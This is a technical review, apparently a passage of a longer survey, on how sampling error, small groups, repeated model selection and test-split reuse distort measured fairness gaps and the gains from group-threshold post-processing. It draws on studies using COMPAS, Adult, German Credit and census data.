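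Bootstrapping, which resamples the test records with replacement, needs a further correction. Each resample contains two layers of sampling error, because the resampled rates vary around the measured rates, which already vary around the true ones. Lum and colleagues calculate the combined variance of a resampled rate as 2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n² and subtract an estimate of this variance instead, which they call the double correction. They then simulate 1,000 datasets in each of four scenarios and count how often a 95% bootstrap interval contains the true variance.

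| Scenario with 100 groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

On the Adult census data, the uncorrected intervals for variation in TPR across racial groups and across age groups excluded zero, which looks like clear evidence of unequal treatment. With the double correction, both intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

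The correction doesn't apply directly to the largest gap, which a fairness limit usually restricts. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022) proposes cross-fitting for a related measure, the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest. Cross-fitting identifies the two extreme groups on some folds and measures their rates on another, so the errors that made those groups look extreme don't carry over. If it picks the wrong groups, though, it will tend to understate the disparity.

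A later refinement stabilises each group's rate before comparing groups. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, point out that rates in small groups move in jumps and can be undefined, for example when a group has no positives. Their cross-prior smoothing adds a few imaginary records to a small group, in the same proportions as the results for everyone else. They tested it on COMPAS and a census income dataset by repeatedly shrinking groups to between 5 and 150 records. In every experiment, smoothing reduced the mean squared error of the estimates, measured against the full group's value.

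Smoothing can also hide part of a real gap. Suppose a model detects 5 of a group's 10 positives, while everyone else has a TPR of 0.80 and 40% of them are positive. Adding ten imaginary records at those rates adds four positives, of which 3.2 count as detected. The group's TPR rises from 0.50 to 8.2/14, or 0.59, and the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21. This may well be a better estimate on average, but it assumes that the small group resembles the others, which is what a fairness check is meant to test.

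Himmelreich and colleagues (2024), including Lum, take a different approach in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. They build fairness metrics from hypothesis tests, so the result depends on the strength of the evidence as well as the size of the gap. In their experiments, these metrics encouraged developers to collect more data on small groups.

### What resampling experiments find

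Several studies measure how much fairness results change when only the sample changes. Ji and colleagues drew 1,000 random test sets of 50, 100 and 200 labelled records from each of four datasets and compared the TPR gap in each with the gap in the full test set. Many estimates were two or three times the full-set gap, and a fairly large share had the opposite sign.

Their remedy uses unlabelled records, which are often plentiful. They learn from the labelled records how each group's scores relate to outcomes, then apply that relationship to the unlabelled records' scores. This reduced the error considerably across their datasets. The method relies on learning the relationship well for each group, and the expected estimate can be wrong by as much as the two groups' calibration errors combined.

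To compare fairness with accuracy, Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty, in *Robustness of Fairness*, trained logistic regression models on COMPAS and bootstrapped 1,150 held-out records 800 times. Their variances appear to be in squared percentage points, which fits the size of the test set. On that reading, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points for a model without race as an input, and the equal opportunity gap had one of 4.5. Post-processing for equal opportunity reduced the average gap from 21.7 points to 3.5 and its standard deviation to 2.5.

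Most of the drop in standard deviation after post-processing is probably an effect of taking absolute values, and the sampling error seems to have stayed about the same. If the signed gap were centred on zero and still had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, its absolute value would average 3.4 with a standard deviation of 2.6, almost exactly what Kamp and colleagues found.

Because of this noise, a group's gap can fall within a fixed limit on one split and exceed it on another. Ferrara and colleagues trained a model on each of 20 random splits of COMPAS and flagged any group whose selection-rate gap exceeded 0.10. They flagged one small group, defined by a combination of race, age and sex, in roughly half of the splits. A significance test detected no gap for that group in any split.

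That consistency arises partly because a test can detect little in a small group. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model gives 90% of people a negative decision, their test can't establish that a group is disadvantaged unless the group has at least 35 members, even if all of them get negative decisions. In a very large group, the same test can flag a gap well below the limit. Testing whether the gap is exactly zero therefore can't replace checking it against the limit, although the interval the test produces is useful for both.

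Group thresholds seem especially unstable on small datasets. In *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023) divided the German Credit dataset of 1,000 applicants into ten cross-validation folds in 10,000 different ways. The equal opportunity gap varied more than accuracy, and it varied most for the post-processing method of Hardt, Price and Srebro. This may be because the method fits its thresholds to a sample, which adds fitting error to the measurement error that affects every method.

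A method that looks better in such a comparison may not actually be better. On German Credit, a method with fairness built into its training had an accuracy of 0.69 and a gap of 0.05, while a post-processed model had an accuracy of 0.61 and a gap of 0.15. But Barrainkua and colleagues put the probability that the first was better on both measures at only 0.23, and the probability that the second was at 0.22.

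Results vary less between splits when the dataset is large. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) repeated a range of fairness methods on ten random splits of Adult and found generally low variance in both accuracy and fairness. This fits the formula, since with about 15,000 test records, a third of them women, the standard error of the selection-rate gap is below 0.01 whatever the selection rates are. The result doesn't carry over to a dataset a tenth of the size or to the smallest groups in Adult.

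Which error a resampling study measures depends on what it resamples and what it refits. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness adjustments to early warning systems, bootstrapped its test set 5,000 times and kept every fitted parameter fixed, as Singh and colleagues did with their threshold. In the worked example above, such a bootstrap would show the measurement error of 0.042 but not the fitting error. To measure the fitting error, the lender would have to resample the development split and set the thresholds again each time.

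A paired bootstrap is a better way to test whether an adjustment changed the gap than comparing two separate intervals. It applies both models to the same resampled records, so much of the error they share cancels out. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) does this with 10,000 resamples of 1,000 test documents. It repeats the analysis for five random seeds and counts how many of the intervals for the change include zero, which makes it easy to spot a result that depends on one lucky seed.

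Bootstrapping doesn't make estimates for very small groups reliable. *One Size Fits None* (2025) bootstrapped a hospital mortality model's test set 1,000 times and found large swings in performance for the smaller subgroups. Readers can at least see the uncertainty when intervals are wide, but in tiny groups the intervals can become misleadingly narrow. For a group of two people in Adult, Ferrara and colleagues obtained a 95% bootstrap interval for the selection-rate gap of −0.204 to −0.192. If both people have the same decision, every resample gives the same rate for the group, so the interval includes no uncertainty about that rate. A Bayesian interval, calculated by first assuming that all rates are possible, ran from −0.190 to 0.488. Ferrara and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method whenever either group has fewer than 30 positive or 30 negative decisions.

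Yang's monitoring system instead suppresses results for groups with fewer than 30 records by default. This prevents false alarms, but it also means nobody checks how the model treats those people. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving small, already marginalised groups out of an analysis could marginalise them further.

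## How much does picking the best of many candidates overstate the gain?

The lender in the previous section fitted a single pair of thresholds, but most developers compare many candidates and keep the one with the smallest gap on the development split. A candidate can have the smallest gap because it is fairer or because chance made its estimate low, so the selected candidate's estimate is too low on average (selection bias).

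Suppose 20 candidates all have a true gap of 0.10, the same as the original model. Their development estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, roughly what 400 positives per group would give for TPRs of 0.80 and 0.70. The lowest of the 20 estimates is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the true gap, at 0.10 − 1.87 × 0.03 = 0.044. The gap seems to have fallen by 56%, but the winner's average gap on the test split is still 0.10.

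| Candidates compared | Average lowest estimate | Apparent cut | Chance that at least one meets a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.065 | 35% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.044 | 56% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 75% | 99% |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to the sampling error. Going from 20 to 100 candidates increases it by about a third, and so does cutting the development split by 45%.

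### Correlated errors and real differences

The example is close to a worst case, because it assumes independent errors and identical candidates. Neither is usually true.

Nearby thresholds of one model make the same decision about almost everyone. If one threshold gives a group a TPR of 0.80 and a slightly higher one gives 0.78, the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.94. The shared error moves all the estimates up or down together, so it doesn't affect which candidate is picked. If every pair of candidates has correlation ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 it falls from 0.056 to 0.018, and the lowest estimate averages 0.082. A fine grid of thresholds for one model can therefore overstate the gain less than a much shorter list of unrelated models. Separately trained models also share some error when they are compared on the same people, since they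 usually agree about most of those people.

Real differences between candidates make part of the gain genuine. Suppose the true gaps vary around 0.10 with standard deviation τ, and the independent errors have standard deviation σ. If both are normally distributed, the real share of the apparent gain over the average candidate is

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the candidates' true fairness gaps average 0.10 with standard deviation τ = 0.02, and each estimate has standard error σ = 0.03, the lowest of 20 estimates averages 0.033. That candidate's true gap averages 0.079, so 31% of its apparent improvement over the average candidate is real. Doubling the size of the development split halves σ² and raises the real share to 47%. If the candidates' estimation errors have a positive correlation ρ, σ²(1 − ρ) replaces σ², which raises the share further.

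### When the least fair model looks fairest

Black, Gillis and Hall (*D-Hacking*, 2024) named the problem after p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis until a result looks statistically significant. The "d" stands for discrimination. The search across models can be deliberate or innocent. Meding and Hagendorff (*Fairness Hacking*, 2023) describe a similar practice in which people search across fairness metrics or sensitive attributes instead.

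Black and her co-authors used Fairlearn to train four types of model to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They used ten random 80/20 splits of each of two datasets, 2,754 Boston mortgage records and the 1,000 applicants in German Credit. The table compares each model's average gap on the ten test sets with its gap on the split where logistic regression did best.

| Model | Boston: average | Boston: that split | German Credit: average | German Credit: that split |
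|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% | 9.22% | 0.80% |
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% | 8.92% | 6.27% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% | 8.59% | 3.59% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% | 8.13% | 5.01% |

On both datasets, logistic regression has the largest average gap of the four models but looks the fairest on its best split. On the mortgage data, its average gap is about twice that of the others, so looking only at the best split hides a large difference. On German Credit, the four averages are within 1.1 points of each other, so the best split shows a difference that is nearly absent on average.

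The small size of the test sets could almost explain the German Credit result by itself. Each test set has only 200 people. Suppose each includes 100 men and 100 women, and a fixed model has true selection rates of 0.74 and 0.66 for the two groups. The standard error of the gap is then 0.065. The measured gap, ignoring its sign, would average about 0.087, which is close to the four averages in the table. The lowest of ten measured gaps would average about 0.016, and more than a third of the time it would be at most 0.008 (0.8%). An uneven split between men and women would make the estimates noisier.

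The mortgage result is harder to explain this way. With 551 people in each test set, the standard error is at most about 0.05 even if the smaller group is only a quarter of them, so the luckiest of ten splits should be at most about 8 points below the average, but the observed drop is 13 points. Each split has its own training data, so the ten logistic regressions were different models, and the one with the 6.74% gap may really have been fairer than the rest. Black and colleagues report how low a gap can look on one split, but they don't check that model on a third sample, which would separate luck from real improvement.

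More elaborate models had the same problem. Among four neural networks trained on the mortgage data, the one with the largest average gap, 10.78%, had a gap of only 0.69% on its best split. The researchers also tried a training method designed to be fair to overlapping subgroups. On German Credit, the logistic regression trained this way had an average gap of 9.85% over five splits but a gap of 0.85% on the first. The decision tree was the fairest on average, with a gap of 3.22%, but had a gap of 6.37% on that first split. Someone who used only the first split would therefore have picked a model that was less fair on average, even without searching for a favorable split.

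### Searching can still find fairer models

Emily Black was also lead author of *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), which argues that firms in lending, housing and employment should have to look for a "less discriminatory alternative" before they deploy a model. Such an alternative serves a firm's business needs equally well with a smaller disparity, and US law on disparate impact can hold a firm liable for refusing one. The argument rests on model multiplicity, which means that many models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. If two models each misjudge 20% of applicants, one may make most of its mistakes on women while the other's mistakes are spread evenly.

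The paper's main practical example is Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to underwrite loans. An independent monitor found models with less disparity and comparable performance after exploring only part of the modelling process. The paper acknowledges limits to its argument. A model with few errors leaves few to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which changes will help most, and the search costs money. A fairer model probably exists, but the improvement may be small.

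In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested whether a firm can recognise the fairer model from a finite sample. They divided the Adult and German Credit datasets into training, evaluation and test data, and trained 10,000 versions of each model by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They then drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap between men's and women's selection rates on the evaluation data, and measured it on the test data. They repeated the draw 2,000 times.

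| Dataset | Model and search | Change in test gap, compared with the average of the 100 | How often the pick had the smallest test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree, resampling | −0.045 | 73% |
| Adult | Logistic regression, resampling | −0.017 | 64% |
| Adult | Random forest, resampling | −0.010 | 37% |
| Adult | Random forest, new seeds | −0.006 | 30% |
| German Credit | Decision tree, resampling | −0.002 | 1.1% |
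| German Credit | Logistic regression, resampling | −0.014 | 1.8% |
| German Credit | Random forest, resampling | −0.006 | 1.3% |
| German Credit | Random forest, new seeds | +0.002 | 0.4% |

On Adult, with 32,561 records, every search reduced the test gap. Utility, a score that rewards true positives and penalises false positives, rose slightly for random forests but fell for logistic regression. On German Credit, none of the changes was statistically significant. The chosen candidate was the fairest of the 100 on the test data about 1% of the time, no better than a random pick. The original disparity there was also very small, so there was less to gain. The 2,000 repetitions redraw the models but keep the same people in each split, so the significance tests don't account for variation between splits.

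Even on Adult, the random forest search usually rejected a model that turned out to be fairer on the test data than the one it selected. Laufer and colleagues conclude that punishing a firm for rejecting such a model may be unwise, because a firm searching in good faith will often reject one.

Laufer and colleagues also show why a small measured gap isn't enough to define a less discriminatory algorithm. A rule could approve exactly the people who repaid in the development data and everyone in the data collected after deployment. It would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for any new applicant. A search over a flexible enough set of candidates can therefore always reach a gap of zero on the data it uses. They propose evaluating an alternative by its projected performance on new people instead, which takes some judgement about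 whether the model is reasonable.

### When further search stops being worthwhile

Firms have objected that a search for less discriminatory models could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) treats the search as a problem of deciding when to stop. A firm retrains a model repeatedly by a fixed random procedure and keeps the version with the lowest measured disparity, but it can't see any version's true disparity in the population. The firm should stop when training one more model would not, on average, reduce the true disparity of the version it keeps by enough to justify the cost of training.

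The method limits the expected reduction by multiplying two numbers:

1. The average improvement if the next model beats the current best. Disparity can't go below zero, so this is at most the current lowest disparity.
2. The probability that the next model beats the current best. After t models (t > 1), this is at most 1 − [1 + (t − 1)/δ]^(−1/(t − 1)), with confidence 1 − δ.

The second limit holds at every t simultaneously, so the firm can check the results after each model and stop at any point. Suppose the lowest measured disparity is 0.05 and δ is 0.05. After 20 models, the probability that another model would measure lower is at most 27%, so another model would reduce the lowest measured disparity by at most 0.013 on average. This limit on the average reduction falls to about 0.006 after 60 models and 0.0005 after 1,000. The bound is conservative, since the 21st of 21 similar models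 has only about a 5% chance of being the best. A firm that wants an expected reduction of at least 0.005 from each new model would stop at 70 models, and one that wants at least 0.001 would stop at about 450.

These limits apply to measured disparity. Carrying them over to true disparity requires another assumption, that the overstatement doesn't shrink as the lowest measured value falls. A measured improvement is then at least as large, on average, as the true one. (The paper's formula for this assumption has the inequality the wrong way round, but the proof needs the version in words.)

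Hays and colleagues treated three datasets on income, employment and mortgages as whole populations, so they knew the true disparities. They drew samples of 3,000 people and retrained three types of model 5,000 times on each sample. The highest and lowest true disparities were often about 20 percentage points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. These ranges cover 225,000 models from 45 samples, so a single search would find a narrower range. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the true disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten.

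A firm can trust its pick more when the true disparities vary more. Their standard deviation across all the samples was 0.010 for logistic regression on the income data and 0.052 for random forests on the mortgage data. With independent measurement errors of 0.03, the formula for the real share gives 10% for the income data and 75% for the mortgage data. Both figures are probably a little high, because part of the spread comes from differences between the samples.

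Under the guarantee, at most 5% of searches should have broken the bound at any point. No method exceeded that rate on the mortgage data, but between 16% and 48% of searches broke the bound on the employment data. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to their simulation, in which a finite pool of models makes the overstatement fluctuate, and they expect real searches to behave better. They may be right, but their check of the assumption uses the reversed inequality, so it doesn't settle the question.

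Hays and colleagues estimate that renting servers to train all of their roughly four million models would cost about $165, so computing time was not the main constraint. On small datasets like these, a firm will run out of people to measure disparity on long before it runs out of models. Their stopping rule also doesn't measure the chosen model's true gap, which could still exceed the fairness limit when the search ends.

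### How far the choice may depend on the data

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) develop a more general theory that covers any use of data to choose a model, whether by training it or by picking from a list. They study the average gap on fresh samples minus the gap on the sample used to choose the model. In neural networks trained on COMPAS, they found this difference with ordinary training and with three fairness methods, especially when there were few training records. Some of the fairness methods reduced the difference slightly, while others increased it, sometimes doubling it.

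Their bounds use mutual information, I, which measures how much someone could learn about the sample from the final model. For demographic parity, a simple version is

expected overstatement ≤ √{(n/2) × E[(1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))²] × I},

where n is the number of records, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers in each group, and E is an average over samples. A choice that ignores the data has I = 0 and no overstatement. A choice among k fixed candidates has I of at most ln k, which is 3.0 for 20 candidates. With 500 people in each group, the bound is then 0.15, nearly three times the 0.056 in the worked example, where the sampling error is similar. With groups of 100 and 900, it is 0.42. For equalized odds, the bound depends on the smallest of the four cells formed by group and outcome.

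Because group sizes had an effect, Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. On COMPAS with 2,500 training records, this cut one method's test gap between men and women from 0.098 to 0.008, but another's only from 0.136 to 0.126. With 250 records, the same two gaps fell from 0.101 to 0.059 and from 0.128 to 0.106. Balanced batches look worth trying, but a smaller test gap doesn't prove that overfitting was the cause, since balancing can also make the model fairer on its training data.

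Developers rarely make just one choice. They look at the results, adjust something and look again. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, extend this kind of bound to a whole sequence of decisions. For demographic parity, the average difference between the measured and true gaps is at most

(1/p₀ + 1/p₁) × √[(κ + ln 2) / 2n],

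where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population and κ is a limit on the information that the choice uses about people's features and groups. The information used at each step adds up. One choice among 20 candidates uses at most 3 units, and ten successive rounds of 20, each guided by the earlier results, use at most 30.

| Choices made on the data | Smaller group's share | Records needed for a bound of 0.05 |
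|---|---|---|
| One choice among 20 | 50% | 11,800 |
| One choice among 20 | 10% | 91,000 |
| Ten rounds of 20 | 50% | 98,000 |

Few development splits are that large. The bounds must hold for the worst possible way of choosing, so they are better for comparing procedures than for certifying a particular model.

They also help decide what counts as a choice. A decision to stop training early counts if it depends on the data. A published validation score or a group's error rate also counts if someone uses it in a later decision. Zamani and colleagues warn that leaving out such disclosures can invalidate the total. Training a model to reveal little about people's groups doesn't remove the problem, because the model can still memorise their other features.

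### How repeated looks use up a test split

A developer who adjusts a threshold after seeing the test gap is using the test split as a second development split. Testing many candidates can also mislead, even if the developer adjusts none of them. Suppose a developer tests the 20 candidates from the worked example, each with a true gap of 0.10, one after another until one meets the limit of 0.05. If the test errors also have a standard deviation of 0.03, there is again a 62% chance that one passes.

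Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, compare three ways to test many hypotheses on held-out data when earlier results influence later ones.

- With a fresh holdout for every test, the number of tests grows only in proportion to the amount of data.
- The reusable holdout, an earlier method, gives a noisy answer from the held-out data only when it disagrees with the data that the analyst has already explored. It can handle a number of bad hypotheses that grows with the square of the holdout's size.
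- Their own method reveals only whether each hypothesis passed, and the analyst stops after a few passes. The number of false hypotheses it can reject grows exponentially with the size of the holdout.

The third method works because the analyst learns very little from a run of failures. If every answer so far has been "fail", the analyst could have written down the next proposal in advance, so the whole list is effectively fixed before the test. The chance of a false pass is then at most the sum of the candidates' individual chances, each of which falls very quickly as the holdout grows. With a test split four times as large, the standard deviation in the example falls to 0.015, and the chance that any of the 20 candidates passes drops from 62% to 0.9%.

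For a fairness limit, this means that whoever holds the test split could report only whether a candidate is within the limit, not its rates. This protects well against candidates far over the limit, but a candidate with a true gap of 0.051 would still pass almost half the time, so the holder would need to apply a cut-off stricter than the limit. A pass also gives no usable estimate of the gap, since it may have taken many attempts. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small holdout to measure whatever passes.

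## How much of the gain from group thresholds survives on test data?

Experiments have given conflicting results on how well group thresholds work on new people. Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, reported that fairness adjustments often fail outside the training data and can widen the gap between groups. Cruz and Hardt found that thresholds chosen on large census samples matched or beat every other method they tried on the test data. Neither these papers nor the later studies report the gaps on both splits, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the gain survives from their published figures.

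Test results alone can still give a rough estimate of how much of the gain survives. A method that forces exact parity brings the gap to about zero on the data used to fit it, so any gap left on the test split is the amount by which parity failed to carry over. If the gap without group thresholds was about the same on both splits, the surviving share of the gain is roughly the share of the test gap that the thresholds removed.

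### What sampling error alone would take away

Some loss is normal even if nothing goes wrong. In the earlier example, with 100 positives in the smaller group and 900 in the larger, thresholds that gave exact parity on the development split kept 76% of a 0.20 gain on the test split. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, keeping the larger group nine times as big and the TPRs at 0.80.

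| Positives in the smaller group, in each split | Average test gap after exact parity | Retained share of a 0.20 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.095 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.048 | 76% |
| 400 | 0.024 | 88% |
| 1,600 | 0.012 | 94% |
| 6,400 | 0.006 | 97% |

The same method can therefore look unreliable in one study and almost perfect in another. If the true gap started at only 0.03, a lender with 100 positives in the smaller group would usually make the gap look worse by aiming for parity.

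### The pessimistic early results

Agrawal and colleagues ran nine experiments, each on a different dataset, including Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. They trained random forests with default settings and repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times, which gave 100 train–test splits per experiment. They compared three methods:

- Reweighing gives some training records more weight before the model learns from them.
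- The equalized odds post-processor flips some of the model's yes-or-no predictions at random, with different probabilities for each group. It is a close relative of group thresholds, but it doesn't use the scores.
- NLinProg, their own method, extends the post-processor to other fairness measures.

In four of the nine experiments, no method reached perfect fairness on the test data. Results varied widely in nearly all nine, and on many splits the adjusted model was less fair than the original. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy.

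They explain this with a formula for the sampling variance of a weighted total, λ × error + (1 − λ) × gap. For demographic parity, the gap contributes (1 − λ)² times the squared standard error given earlier. A simulation with 20,000 records confirmed that fairness estimates vary more as one group becomes rarer.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a partial adjustment can work better than a full one. For the post-processors, a partial adjustment means multiplying the flipping probabilities by a number between 0 and 1. Partial adjustment gave a fairer model on new data in 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method.

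The formula supports this conclusion less directly than it seems to. It treats the classifier as fixed, so it describes how precisely one model can be measured on a sample, not how much the adjustment varies from sample to sample. Putting less weight on the gap lowers the variance of the total only because the total then contains less of the gap. Partial adjustment may still help, because a full correction based on a noisy estimate can overshoot. The 12 successes are consistent with that, but they are fewer than half of the combinations.

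Three features of the experiments probably made the post-processor look worse than it is. First, six of the nine experiments used a fairness measure that equalized odds doesn't target, such as the share of actual positives among the people the model rejects. Agrawal and colleagues say that worse fairness was to be expected in a follow-up experiment on Adult for this reason. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt similarly found across eight datasets that fairness methods could do well on one measure and badly on another.

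The choice of data for fitting the post-processor probably mattered too. The paper describes only training and test data for each split, which suggests that the post-processor was fitted on the same records as the forest. If so, there may have been hardly any gap in those records to correct, as with the tree-based models in the OxonFair comparison. On COMPAS, the post-processor barely changed fairness or accuracy.

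The test folds were also small. Each German Credit fold had 100 people, so the results would have varied a lot even if the method had worked perfectly.

In *A Comparative Study of Fairness-Enhancing Interventions in Machine Learning* (2019), Friedler and colleagues compared fairness methods across train–test splits. According to Gardner and colleagues, many of the methods performed differently from one split to the next. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, but measurement error also makes results vary between splits. It is also unclear how far the results apply to group thresholds, which are a post-processing method. Gardner and colleagues say the study covers post-processing, but Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, in *ABCFair* (2024), count no post-processing methods in it.

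### Large census samples

Cruz and Hardt used far more data. Their five main tasks, such as predicting income or health insurance coverage, come from the American Community Survey and have between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. They compared four racial groups and measured the equalized odds gap. Across all their experiments, they trained 11,000 models, some with one of five fairness methods and some without.

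"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" argues that earlier comparisons treated thresholds unfairly in two ways. Researchers usually set thresholds for exact parity but let other methods leave a gap between groups, which lowers accuracy less. They also compared methods built on different base models, so a method could win because its underlying scores were better.

They solve the second problem with "unprocessing", which means taking any model, including one trained to be fair, and finding the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy with no fairness limit. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are. On the validation split, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and set its thresholds for each permitted gap.

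On every task, this single model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the other models at every level of the gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The chosen model always used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. On three of the five census tasks, it had been trained with a fairness method, so those methods sometimes produced the best scores even though adjusting thresholds gave the best trade-off.

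The thresholds were chosen on validation data and the gains were measured on test data, so the gains carried over. The paper plots the test results without the matching validation gaps, so we don't know exactly how much of the gain was lost between the two splits. The loss should be tiny with this much data. If the smallest group makes up 5% of the income data and a third of its members are positive, the validation split has about 5,500 positives from that group. Fitting and measurement error together would then shift the group's TPR by only about 0.008.

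Sample size seems to matter in Cruz and Hardt's own results. They repeated the experiment on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), with 23,380 records for training, 10,020 for validation and 15,675 for testing. The thresholds again matched or beat the other methods, but the confidence intervals were the widest in the study, even though those intervals leave out the uncertainty in the thresholds.

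The choice of groups also affects how much gain is available. With only the two largest racial groups, the income model's gap before adjustment was 0.16 instead of 0.38. On the other four tasks, the gap was below 0.1, and on two of them it was below 0.01, which leaves almost nothing for thresholds to improve.

Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because of problems with the data. Their main evidence therefore comes from a very different kind of dataset from most of those Agrawal and colleagues used, so both sets of results can be right.

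### Narla's comparison of training and held-out thresholds

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on which split to fit thresholds on. Narla applied Fairlearn's threshold method to eight evaluations from seven independent sources, since two use the same law school data. The models were logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, all with default settings, in 21 combinations of model and evaluation. Narla fitted the thresholds on the training split, as Fairlearn's documented examples do.

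The table shows the demographic parity gap on the test data before and after the adjustment, leaving out the duplicate law school evaluation.

| Data | Records used | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.857 → 0.571 |
| Census income | 100,000 | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.302 → 0.373 |
| Law school | 18,692 | 0.329 → 0.010 | 0.336 → 0.012 | 0.342 → 0.014 |
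| Student maths | 395 | 0.212 → 0.010 | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.237 → 0.215 |
| MEPS | 15,830 | 0.069 → 0.013 | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.092 → 0.013 |
| Consumer loans | 100,000 | 0.018 → 0.019 | not run | 0.024 → 0.018 |
| Agricultural loans | 15,845 | 0.005 → 0.016 | not run | 0.009 → 0.031 |

Fourteen of the 21 combinations started with a gap above 0.2, and the thresholds narrowed it in nine of them. If the law school data is counted only once, the thresholds narrowed the gap in 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 combinations, depending on which evaluation is kept. Four combinations started below 0.05, and the gap widened in three of them.

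#### Tiny groups

Four of the five failures with a large starting gap come from COMPAS and the census data, where Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest of several racial groups. The COMPAS test set has seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. At least one of these two groups is the highest or lowest in every COMPAS gap in the table. Four of the six gaps are multiples of one seventh (0.571 is 4/7, 0.714 is 5/7 and appears twice, and 0.857 is 6/7), so they appear to compare the seven Asian defendants with the one Native American defendant. Changing the decision for one Asian defendant would change such a gap by 0.14.

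Narla therefore measured the gaps again, excluding groups with fewer than 30 test records. This removed 8 of the 1,235 COMPAS records and 30 of the 20,000 census records.

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.385 | 0.187 | 51% |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.202 | 0.163 | 19% |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 0.361 | 0.200 | 45% |
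| Census, logistic regression | 0.301 | 0.114 | 62% |
| Census, random forest | 0.276 | 0.177 | 36% |
| Census, gradient boosting | 0.302 | 0.078 | 74% |

The thresholds now narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 combinations. If the law school data is counted only once, that becomes 10 of 11 or 11 of 12. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, the last column is also a rough estimate of the retained share. The estimate is much less reliable for random forests, because their gaps on the training data can be quite different from their gaps on new people.

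The thresholds removed about 97% of the gap on the law school data but at most 74% on the census sample, which is five times as large. The size of the smallest group seems to matter more than the size of the dataset. The law school evaluation has only two racial groups, whereas one of the remaining census groups has just 33 test records, so a selection rate of 50% in that group has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

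A minimum group size makes the measurement more stable, but it doesn't make the thresholds fairer for the people it leaves out. They still receive decisions from thresholds fitted to a handful of records. Some groups can also be missing from the test set by chance, as sometimes happened with groups such as Asian women under 25 in the COMPAS splits that Ferrara and colleagues used.

#### Random forests

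The remaining failure was the random forest on the student data, where the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. The random forest's gap on MEPS started below the 0.2 cut-off and nearly tripled. Both forests had fitted their training records almost perfectly, with accuracies of 1.000 on the student data and 0.996 on MEPS.

An extreme example shows how this can widen a gap. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are positive in the training data, and the forest scores every training positive above 0.7 and every training negative below 0.3. To select half of each group, the method must set group A's threshold within the positives' scores, say at 0.8, and group B's within the negatives' scores, say at 0.2. New people's scores are much less extreme. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, the thresholds select 20% of group A and 80% of group B, a gap of 0.60 in group B's favour.

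Narla tested this explanation by fitting the thresholds on a held-out quarter of the training split instead.

| Random forest | Before adjustment | Thresholds from training records | Thresholds from held-out records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student maths | 0.235 | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| MEPS | 0.089 (0.086 in the held-out run) | 0.253 | 0.037 |

The MEPS result is the more convincing of the two. If the MEPS test set is a fifth of the records, like Narla's COMPAS and census test sets, it would contain 3,166 people. With two groups, the smaller making up at least 30% of the total, the standard error of the gap is at most about 0.02, so chance can't explain the difference between 0.253 and 0.037.

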